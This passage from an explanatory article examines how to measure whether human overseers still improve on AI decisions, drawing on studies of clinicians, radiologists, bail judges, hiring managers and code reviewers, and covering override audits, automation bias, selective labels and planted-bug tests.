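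which here is −20/1,000, or a loss of 2 percentage points. The team doesn't need to know how the AI did on the other 920 decisions. If it was right in 900 of the 1,000, the corrections brought that down to 880, and if it was right in 700, they brought it down to 680.

McNemar's test applies here too. The statistic is (50 − 30)² / 80 = 5.0, which is above the threshold of 3.84, so the loss is probably not due to chance. With only 20 overrides, split 12 to 8, the statistic would be 0.8 and the team could conclude very little.

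The overseer in this example does have some skill. Suppose the AI was wrong in 100 of the 1,000 cases. Someone who overrode 80 cases at random would be right about eight times, whereas this overseer was right 30 times. They can tell which AI answers are doubtful, but they act on their doubts too often. The team could have them send doubtful cases to a second reviewer instead, or override only when they are certain. Suppose they had marked 25 of the overrides as certain and been right in 18 of them. Keeping only those 25 would have turned the loss of 20 into a gain of 11. The team should confirm a rule like this on new cases, because it chose the rule after seeing the results.

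Counting every mistake equally can also mislead. If the 30 overrides that corrected an error caught missed tumors, and the 50 that introduced an error led to unnecessary follow-up appointments, the overrides may well have been worth it. An audit should therefore count overrides from yes to no separately from overrides from no to yes.

All of this requires saving the AI's original output before the overseer changes it. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a proposed design for recording clinicians' overrides, says the record should also include what the clinician did instead, and should stay linked to the patient so that staff can add the outcome later. It warns that clinicians who handle dozens of recommendations an hour won't tolerate even ten seconds of form-filling for each, so recording an override must take no more than one or two clicks. When a person steers the AI from the start, as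 many programmers do, there is no untouched output to save, so the team has to run the AI alone on a sample of the same tasks.

### Doctors who edit an AI's answers

Overrides are harder to count when the AI writes text, because an edit can make an answer slightly better or worse without making it right or wrong. Graders can instead score both the original and the edited version. OpenAI did this for medical advice with HealthBench, its 2025 benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic conversations, and replies are scored on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and communication.

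Doctors who wrote replies without AI scored lowest. Doctors given replies by OpenAI's September 2024 models improved on them, but those given replies by the April 2025 models could not. On this task and by this measure, the models had overtaken doctors working alone by September 2024, and within about seven months doctors could no longer improve the models' replies. If a hospital had found in autumn 2024 that its doctors' edits helped, that result would have been out of date by the following spring.

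This result may understate how much doctors help. Doctors don't normally write long chat replies, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the task may suit the AI better. GPT-4.1 graded the replies and was also one of the models that beat the doctors, although its grades agreed with doctors' grades about as well as doctors agree with one another. An average score can also hide the most valuable corrections. If a doctor makes 99 good replies slightly worse and removes a dangerous error from the hundredth, the average may not improve, but most patients would want the doctor to keep checking.

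HealthBench Professional (2026) uses 525 harder tasks based on clinicians' own conversations with AI. OpenAI gave each task to a physician from the relevant specialty, who had unlimited time and internet access. The scores below come from OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for clinicians, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

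| Task | Physicians | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultation | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |
| All tasks | 43.7 | 48.1 | 59.0 |

*OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that about a third of the tasks came from physicians who were trying to make the models fail, and that hard conversations were overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. This selection probably worked against the AI, which makes its lead more convincing. But OpenAI built the benchmark, and GPT-5.4 graded the answers.

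The physicians in this comparison worked without AI, so their scores are evidence that ChatGPT has overtaken them at answering the questions, but don't show whether they could have improved its answers. On difficult questions from ordinary use, the physicians and ChatGPT for Clinicians were statistically tied. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors' corrections still help should probably start with questions like these, and would have to repeat the editing test from the original HealthBench.

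### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on joint work, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, a person and an AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The pair did 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

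One research group tested both situations with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

On the hotel reviews, people gained 14 points from the AI but would have done better by accepting all of its answers. On the birds, their changes to the AI's answers gained 17 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing whether to trust themselves or the AI. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

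The type of task also mattered. The pair did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone when people chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 better when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance because it rests on only 34 results. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had reached its answer, made no significant difference.

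Studies of newer AI have not overturned the main result. *Confirmation bias* points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have been an early sign of improvement. But the October 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues found a larger shortfall, 0.35, across 54 experiments. Without eight outliers, the shortfall is 0.20, which is still statistically significant. The update includes only peer-reviewed work, so it probably underrepresents the newest models.

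The update found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is the usual arrangement in oversight. A person who can no longer improve the AI's decisions might still do part of the work better than the AI. The researchers call their analysis of divided work exploratory because those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways.

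In some recent studies, a weaker human partner did improve on the AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. They also beat their own unaided scores on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they can't just have been copying its answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of questions correctly, compared with slightly more than a third for the people alone and a little over half for a randomly chosen AI from the team. Even someone who always knew which of the team's AIs to believe would have got only about three quarters right, which suggests that the people contributed some knowledge of their own.

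Part of the disagreement may come from how the person's judgement is combined with the AI's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, made by people and AI models for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and AI made different mistakes that tended to cancel out. Combining diagnoses in this way differs from letting a doctor overrule an AI, so an overseer whose overrides do harm may still help by giving an independent second opinion.

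An overseer's opinion can be less useful if they see the AI's answer first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI was unsure of its answer. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had got right. On those it had got wrong, where a correction would have been useful, accuracy rose by only 5.3 points, which could have been chance.

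### Overrides in a hospital

Researchers running an experiment know the right answers, but in a hospital, finding them can be the hardest part of an override audit. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied an AI that checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. They analyzed 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists in one American health system, with slightly more than half of the scans taken after the AI was introduced. When the AI finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert, but the radiologist makes the diagnosis.

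In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings. By the second year they rejected 12%, and after that the rate was roughly stable. When the AI found no clot, they diagnosed one anyway in only 2–3% of cases. They may have rejected fewer positive findings because they had learned that the alerts were usually right, or because they had stopped checking them properly. The override rate would fall either way, so we can't use it to tell whether the overrides were helping.

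Radiologists also varied widely around the average. Even after five years, some rejected about half of the AI's positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, some radiologists must have been handling the alerts better than others.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues used follow-up scans to check the first readings. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan the AI had also read, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. The radiologist and the AI had disagreed about very few of these patients. The published percentages and test statistics imply that the AI had reported a clot and the radiologist had rejected the finding in 26 of them. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 17 of the 26 had no clot and that eight did. In another 48 patients, only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan. Both found no clot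 on the second scan in 26 of these 48.

It is tempting to count the 17 as wins for the radiologists and the 26 as wins for the AI, but the second scan can't settle who was right about the first:

- Patients who return are unusual. They may have new symptoms, or a doctor who doubts the first result. Patients over whom the radiologist and the AI had disagreed came back about twice as often as the others.
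- A patient with a diagnosed clot normally receives blood thinners, and the clot may have dissolved by the second scan. Even where the radiologist and the AI had both seen a clot at first, they agreed on one again in only 36% of the patients who returned.
- A clot on the second scan may be new, so it doesn't prove that the radiologist missed one on the first.

Death rates are another possible check. They were roughly unchanged after the AI arrived, but radiologists disputed too few scans for a change to be visible. About 5% of all the patients died within 30 days, and radiologists rejected a positive finding in 1.7% of scans. If half of those findings were real clots, and missing one raised the risk of death by 20 percentage points (about the difference between treated and untreated patients), overall mortality would rise by less than 0.2 points.

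Having independent specialists judge these overrides would be a better way to score them. The radiologists and the AI disagreed on 3.3% of scans, or roughly 2,000, and rereading a random sample of a few hundred would be enough for a useful estimate.

### When the decision hides the truth

Somebody can read the scans again, but when a parole board refuses release, nobody can ever find out whether release would have been the right decision. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where the court learns whether a defendant appears in court and stays out of trouble only if the judge releases them before trial.

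An audit of overrides can be missing the outcomes of most cases. Suppose a judge overrides 80 of an algorithm's recommendations, detaining 50 people it would have released and releasing 30 it would have detained. Of the 30 released, 20 commit no offense and appear in court, so the judge seems to be right two-thirds of the time. But the audit can't observe how the 50 detained people would have behaved if released. The judge could have been right in as few as 20 of the 80 cases (25%), if all 50 would have behaved well, or as many as 70 (88%), if all 50 would have offended or failed to appear.

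The problem also affects AI systems that learn from such records. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that these systems learn what happens to the people a human selected, which may differ from what would happen to everyone.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around the problem with 37,855 bail cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm gave each defendant risk scores from 1 to 6 and recommended release or detention. The 62 judges saw the recommendation and could override it. They did so in 18% of cases, including more than half of those in which the algorithm recommended detention.

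A judge might overrule the algorithm just because they prefer to release more people, or fewer. This is a difference in policy and says nothing about who is better at predicting which defendants will offend. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate

Misconduct here means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime, and both rates are shares of the people released. If a judge released 83% of defendants, the comparison is with the 83% that the algorithm rated safest. A positive result means the judge's decisions led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have.

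The judge's misconduct rate is easy to observe, but the algorithm's isn't, because some of the people it would have released were in jail. However, the court assigned judges to shifts almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants, and some released many more of them than others. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see a misconduct rate of 12% and judges who release 90% see 14%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives 16%, an estimate of the misconduct rate if the whole group were released. The researchers repeated this calculation for many risk scores to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

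They found that the judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, a simple points system based on facts such as age and criminal record, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to choose their overrides at random. Because the judges had the algorithm's advice when they decided, this is direct evidence of a crossover in joint work for most of them.

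The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, so a court could not have told them apart by their override rates. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants just after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

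The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the line can be extended reliably to a judge who releases everyone. The researchers got similar answers when they drew the line in other ways. The second is that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law there requires. A judge who cares mostly about violent crime could look unskilled if the measure also counts missed court dates, but the results were similar when the researchers looked at each type of misconduct separately.

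Without the random assignment, the researchers could have said only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on whether they assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant. Even with random assignment, their estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to show which ones were in the top 10%. A court that wanted to let only its best judges overrule the algorithm would need many more cases per judge.

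### Managers who hire against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, faced the same problem at 15 companies hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call center work. The companies had started using an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. The median worker stayed only 99 days, so the main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Introducing the test increased the length of stay by about 15%, according to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*. Managers could still choose whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over an available applicant with a better color.

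The researchers could not observe how long rejected applicants would have stayed, so they compared managers with one another. If managers made exceptions only when they had noticed something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. But among 445 managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. In the companies that measured output per hour, exceptions did not go with higher output, which suggests that managers were not accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers.

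This evidence is weaker than the evidence about judges. Applicants were not randomly assigned to managers, and the researchers could not see job offers. If the green applicants turned a job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the data would show an exception that the manager never chose to make. The comparison also doesn't show that managers should never make exceptions. Each manager's few clearest exceptions might have been good ones, and the harm might have come from managers who made many more.

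The method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range for the algorithm's performance if the records leave out something that influenced the overseer's decision, such as how a defendant behaved in court. It gives a single estimate only under stronger assumptions, including that the records contain everything relevant to the decision.

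A team that runs its own oversight can avoid much of this difficulty by planning ahead. Programmers can run a rejected code change in a test environment and see whether it fails. Where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, a company can pick a random tenth of the overseer's overrides, let the AI's decision stand in those cases, and compare their outcomes with those of the other overrides. At 80 overrides per 1,000 decisions, that yields only eight such cases, so the comparison would require many decisions or a long wait. It would also be unacceptable for decisions such as whether to treat a suspected clot. But almost any team with several overseers can assign cases to them at random, which takes little effort and would let the team use the method from the bail study later.

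## Telling justified trust from automation bias

The radiologists who came to reject fewer of the AI's blood-clot alerts may have been right to trust it, or they may have stopped checking. The overseer in the audit example overrode the AI in 80 of 1,000 decisions and was right in 30 of those. Suppose that a year later they override it in only 30 of 1,000. If they are right in 25 of those, they have dropped most of their bad overrides and kept nearly all the good ones, which takes careful checking. If they are right in only 11, about the same proportion as before, they are probably just disagreeing less often.

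Accuracy rises in both cases. The careful overseer now adds 20 correct decisions per 1,000, and the careless one loses eight instead of 20 because they override the AI less often. The override rate can therefore fall and accuracy can rise even when the overseer no longer checks anything.

Justified trust differs from automation bias in how overseers respond when the AI is wrong. Overseers whose trust is justified still reject most of the errors they could have found alone, while those who have stopped checking accept right and wrong answers alike.

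### Accurate advice that did not help

Agarwal and colleagues tested how professionals combine an AI's judgement with their own by having 227 radiologists read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients at Stanford. Each case came in one of four versions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. This separates the effect of the AI's predictions from the effect of the history. The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays and gave a probability for each condition, but its predictions did not use the history. The radiologists gave their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

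Most of them (159) saw each patient only once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four versions, with at least two weeks between readings, and 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. These two smaller groups made it possible to compare each person's answers across repeated readings of the same patient.

Five chest specialists with at least ten years' experience set the reference answers. A condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a radiologist or the AI would give a higher probability to a random patient with the condition than to a random one without it. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have scored 0.88.

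Showing the radiologists the AI's predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to those predictions, but on average no closer to the specialists' answers. Showing them the clinical history reduced their error by 4%. The AI's predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects canceled out.

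The 78% figure depends heavily on the answer key. With the other participants' average answers as the key, the AI was ahead of only 43% or 48% of the radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the clinical history. The specialists' key is probably better, since the participants may share mistakes, but a hospital could have drawn opposite conclusions from the two keys. The lack of a clear benefit from showing the predictions depends less on the key. Across the alternative keys, the effect on the radiologists' average error ranged from a 3% reduction to a 9% increase.

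### Two errors in using advice

To explain this result, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists update their beliefs. It uses odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so 20% becomes 0.25:

log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients with the condition than among those without it. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would give the AI's evidence (b) and their own (d) a weight of 1 each, and would calculate the ratio only among patients who looked the same to them. A person shows automation neglect if b is smaller than d, and automation bias if b is larger. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own.

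The second error is in the ratio itself. In the best-fitting model, radiologists used the ratio for patients in general, as though the AI's prediction were independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose that 15% of patients have a condition and the AI gives this patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, that prediction is evidence for the condition, with a ratio of about 2.4. But the radiologist has already seen a faint shadow on the X-ray and put the chance at 20%. If the AI usually gives such shadows a much higher probability when the condition is present, 30% is slight evidence against the condition. With a ratio of 0.8, the radiologist should lower the estimate to 17%. A radiologist who uses 2.4 and the estimated weights raises it to 27% instead, partly because d is below 1 and so pulls every estimate toward 50%. The real radiologists made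 this kind of mistake when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, raising their estimates on average although the evidence called for lowering them.

Underweighting the AI can't by itself make its advice harmful. Suppose a patient needs follow-up if the probability is above 33%, and the radiologist starts at 20% when the right answer, given all the evidence, is 60%. Someone who underweights the AI stops partway. If they stop at 40%, they correctly order follow-up, and if they stop at 30%, they make the same decision as they would have without the AI. (Strictly, this holds only if d is exactly 1.)

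Treating the AI as independent can turn a correct decision into an incorrect one by pushing the estimate past the right answer or in the wrong direction. Overweighting the AI can also make a correct decision incorrect. If the right answer is 30% and the radiologist goes from 20% to 45%, the patient gets follow-up they don't need.

The table divides the radiologists' assessments by what would happen if they treated the AI as independent evidence. Error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' answer.

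| Change in the radiologist's estimate | Share of assessments | Effect of the AI on error, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right direction, no larger than it should be | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| Right direction, but too large | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 |

Weighted by their shares, the gains in the first row and the losses in the other two almost exactly cancel.

Neglect and bias can therefore occur in the same person. A radiologist may give the AI too little weight in general, and so miss what only the AI noticed. The same radiologist may give it too much weight when it only repeats what they have already seen, because they count the same evidence twice. Telling this radiologist to trust the AI more, or less, would fix one mistake and worsen the other. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would be better to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who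 doesn't see its prediction.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Other researchers have given people wrong advice on purpose. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

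| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. Because nobody rated the mammograms unaided, we can't tell whether the automation bias was as severe as it looks. If the very experienced radiologists would have got 75% right alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 30 points. If they would have got 50% right, the wrong suggestions lowered it by less than five points and the right ones raised it by 32. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the results don't carry over directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

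*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how a real AI's mistakes affected ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases alone, then assessed them again with the AI six weeks later. In the 14 cancer cases that the AI had missed, their median recall fell from 71% to 39%. In the 14 healthy cases where the AI had raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI, up from 21% alone.

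Perhaps misses are more dangerous because, unlike false alarms, they don't give the reader a particular spot to examine. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers suggest that vendors concentrate on reducing misses. But the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, a far higher rate than in ordinary screening, so the result doesn't show that the AI makes readers worse overall. All the readers also used the AI on their second reading, so practice may explain some of the change.

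A smaller experiment on brain scans also suggests that experience protects readers against an AI's false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI wrongly marked aneurysms on some scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

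Taib and colleagues also tracked their readers' eyes and found that they looked at slightly fewer places per second in the cancer cases that the AI had missed. This suggests that they checked less thoroughly, but looking less is not harmful if the AI directs attention to the right places. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tracked eye movements across 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and found higher average accuracy with AI. A team that records reading times or eye movements therefore still needs to know how often its readers catch errors.

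Explanations might reduce automation bias, since they give the overseer something to check. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment that the radiologist Paul Yi and others ran with 220 physicians. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right three times out of four. The AI explained its advice to some physicians by drawing a box around the suspicious area, and to others by showing a similar X-ray from an earlier case.

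When the AI's advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw similar X-rays. When it was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. The boxes also made physicians agree with the AI faster, whether or not it was right. On these numbers, physicians would still do better overall with boxes as long as the AI was right more than a quarter of the time. Quicker agreement can improve results even if the overseer is no better at spotting the AI's errors.

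Correct information in an AI's explanation can also mislead people into agreeing with a wrong answer, as *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found.

### How much radiologists differ

Averages can hide large differences between people. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI's predictions. Later analyses of the data found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more. The result for experience is compatible with Dratsch and colleagues' finding, because people who are less easily misled by an AI may also gain less from it when it is right.

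A hospital therefore can't use seniority to decide which radiologists should get the AI. It has to test each one. It should measure their unaided skill on one group of patients and their gain from the AI on another. A radiologist who happens to do badly on one set of X-rays will probably do better on a second reading even without the AI, and the hospital could easily credit the AI with the improvement.

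People's stated opinions of an AI are also a poor guide to how they use it. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists read eight X-rays with written advice. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers told some of the radiologists that it came from an AI. Those radiologists rated the advice lower but followed it just as often as the others did, including when it was wrong. Staff saying in a survey that they distrust an AI is therefore little evidence that they are checking it.

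Each radiologist received wrong advice twice. About 28% rejected it both times and another 28% got both cases wrong. The researchers took this as evidence that some people are much easier to mislead than others, but the split could be due to chance. If every radiologist had had a 50% chance of rejecting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would have rejected both and 25% neither. The radiologists may have differed, but two cases each are too few to show it.

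### The switching test

To find out whether an overseer's trust is justified, a team can measure how often they switch to the AI's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. The test works like this:

1. The overseer records an answer before seeing the AI's.
2. The team reveals the AI's answer, and the overseer records a final one.
3. Some of the cases are ones where the team knows that the AI is wrong, ideally from its own past mistakes, because invented errors may be easier or harder to spot.
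4. The team looks only at the cases where the overseer's first answer differed from the AI's, and calculates the switching rate separately for those where the AI was right and those where it was wrong.

Identifying automation bias requires knowing what a person answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. But Taib and colleagues' readers missed about 29% of the relevant cancers even without the AI, so this rule would count some mistakes they would have made anyway as automation bias.

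Suppose three reviewers each at first disagree with the AI on 80 yes/no test cases, and the AI is right in 40 of them. In ordinary work, each reviewer disagrees with the AI in 100 of every 1,000 cases, and the AI is right in 70 of those. The last two columns apply the switching rates from the test to ordinary work and give the change in correct decisions per 1,000 cases.

| Reviewer | Switches when AI is right | Switches when AI is wrong | Compared with reviewer alone | Compared with AI alone |
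| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | +50 | +10 |
| B | 36 of 40 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | +36 | −4 |
| C | 8 of 40 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | +8 | −32 |

The last column comes from

change = 30 × (1 − switching rate when AI is wrong) − 70 × (1 − switching rate when AI is right)

For reviewer A, this is 30 × 0.8 − 70 × 0.2 = 10. All three reviewers do better with the AI than alone, but only A improves on the AI's own answers.

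Reviewer C shows automation neglect, since the AI is usually right when they disagree and C rarely listens. Reviewer B is harder to judge. B can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, so it is sensible for B to accept nearly everything. The AI's record may even justify B's trust, but B's approval is useless as a check. The team should either have A do the checking or find out whether B has stopped looking for errors or just can't see them. B's first answers help here. In this example, B initially had the right answer in 40 cases where the AI was wrong, but abandoned it in 36 of them.

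Asking reviewers why they switched can also help. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who changed a rating sometimes said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes said they trusted it more than themselves. The first reason suggests they had looked at the image again. When they changed only their confidence and not the rating, the main reason was trust in the AI.

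Writing down an answer may make reviewers more attached to it, so they may switch less in this test than in ordinary work, where they often see the AI's answer first. A team can check this by showing the AI's answer first in a random half of the known-wrong cases and comparing how many errors reviewers catch. The test also needs many disagreements. With 40 disagreements of each kind, switching rates of 70% and 50% would be too close to tell apart with confidence.

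### Wrong advice in live work

The experiments used old cases, so the wrong advice could not harm a patient. Giving a doctor false AI output about a current patient is much harder to justify. Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest that many doctors would follow it, and a colleague assigned to intervene might act too late. It is safer to put old cases with known outcomes into the normal queue and keep the answers out of patients' records.

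Staff should know that the queue contains test cases and how managers will use the results, but not which cases they are. Knowing this may make them more careful than usual, so they probably check better during the test than in their ordinary work. The test also takes time away from real patients. It might need 300 cases to produce enough disagreements, including ordinary cases that keep the AI's error rate believable. At the 2.8 minutes per patient that Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists took, each person would spend about 14 hours on the cases before looking at the AI's answers.

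Afterward, the team should tell staff which of the AI's errors it selected for the test. Otherwise, staff may think the AI is wrong more often than it is and start ignoring good advice, as people in the algorithm-aversion experiments did after seeing a model's errors. Gaube and colleagues suggest using a library of test cases to show physicians an AI's strengths and weaknesses, so the same cases could also be used for training.

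A team can also run the test in live work without any false advice, by hiding the AI's real output in a random share of cases until the overseer has recorded an answer. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends that radiologists always form their own reading first and note every disagreement. Testing without false advice is slower because the AI's real errors are rare. In the reviewers' example, the team would need about 1,300 cases to collect 40 disagreements in which the AI was wrong, and would still have to find out who was right. Hiding the output is unsafe where the AI's alert speeds up urgent treatment, as it can for a blood clot in the lungs, so those cases should stay out of the test.

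## Measuring who finds more faults in code review

Unlike a scan in the radiology experiments, which either showed a condition or didn't, a proposed code change can contain any number of faults, and nobody knows how many. If a reviewer reports six real faults, that could be all of them or a tenth of them. This makes it hard to measure recall, the share of faults found, for either the person or the AI, so a team can use both for years without learning which finds more.

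Finding faults is only part of code review. Colleagues also use it to learn from each other how the code works. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Over 95% of the AI reviewers' comments were about defects or ways to improve the code, while people also asked questions, discussed testing and passed on knowledge. An AI that finds more faults than a human reviewer has overtaken them in judging code, but the team may still need the human for the other parts of review.

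A team can measure recall without a complete answer key by planting faults in the code, comparing the human's and the AI's lists of faults, or checking what one finds after the other has finished.

### Planted errors

The person and the AI review the same altered code separately. OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind in 2024, with models that are now long out of date. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to write comments on faults in code. The test worked like this:

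1. Contractors added subtle bugs to short programs that ChatGPT had written, mostly in Python, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review.
2. Contractors from the same pool, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed the altered programs. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.
3. Contractors compared four reviews of the same program without knowing who had written them, and recorded whether each review mentioned the planted bug.

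CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers. So by mid-2024, AI had overtaken these contractors at reviewing short programs. This may have happened earlier, since ChatGPT did it without special training.

The contractors were not the best reviewers available, and McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely beat the models. They attributed the contractors' low score mostly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries. A reviewer who reports more problems is more likely to mention the planted one, but also to report problems that don't exist. The models invented bugs and raised trivial objections more often than people did.

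When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, their reviews caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented ones. The contractors often deleted comments and less often added them. They no longer improved the AI's recall but still improved its precision, so whether the crossover in joint work had happened depends on whether a team needs recall or precision.

The cost of false alarms determines how much precision a team needs. Trębacz and colleagues trained OpenAI's later reviewer to make a comment only if its expected benefit is positive:

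expected benefit = P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching an ordinary bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 minutes. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 37.5% chance of being right. If catching the bug saves ten hours, a chance of about 5% is enough. A comparison of two reviewers should therefore report serious and minor faults separately, along with the number of false alarms.

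The choice of bugs can favor the AI or the human reviewers. OpenAI's contractors checked that an AI critic missed each planted bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the test harder for the AI and its lead more convincing. OpenAI also used bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and a person had already caught. These were more natural but easier for people, and raters preferred the models' reviews to human ones in 63% of cases, compared with over 80% for the planted bugs.

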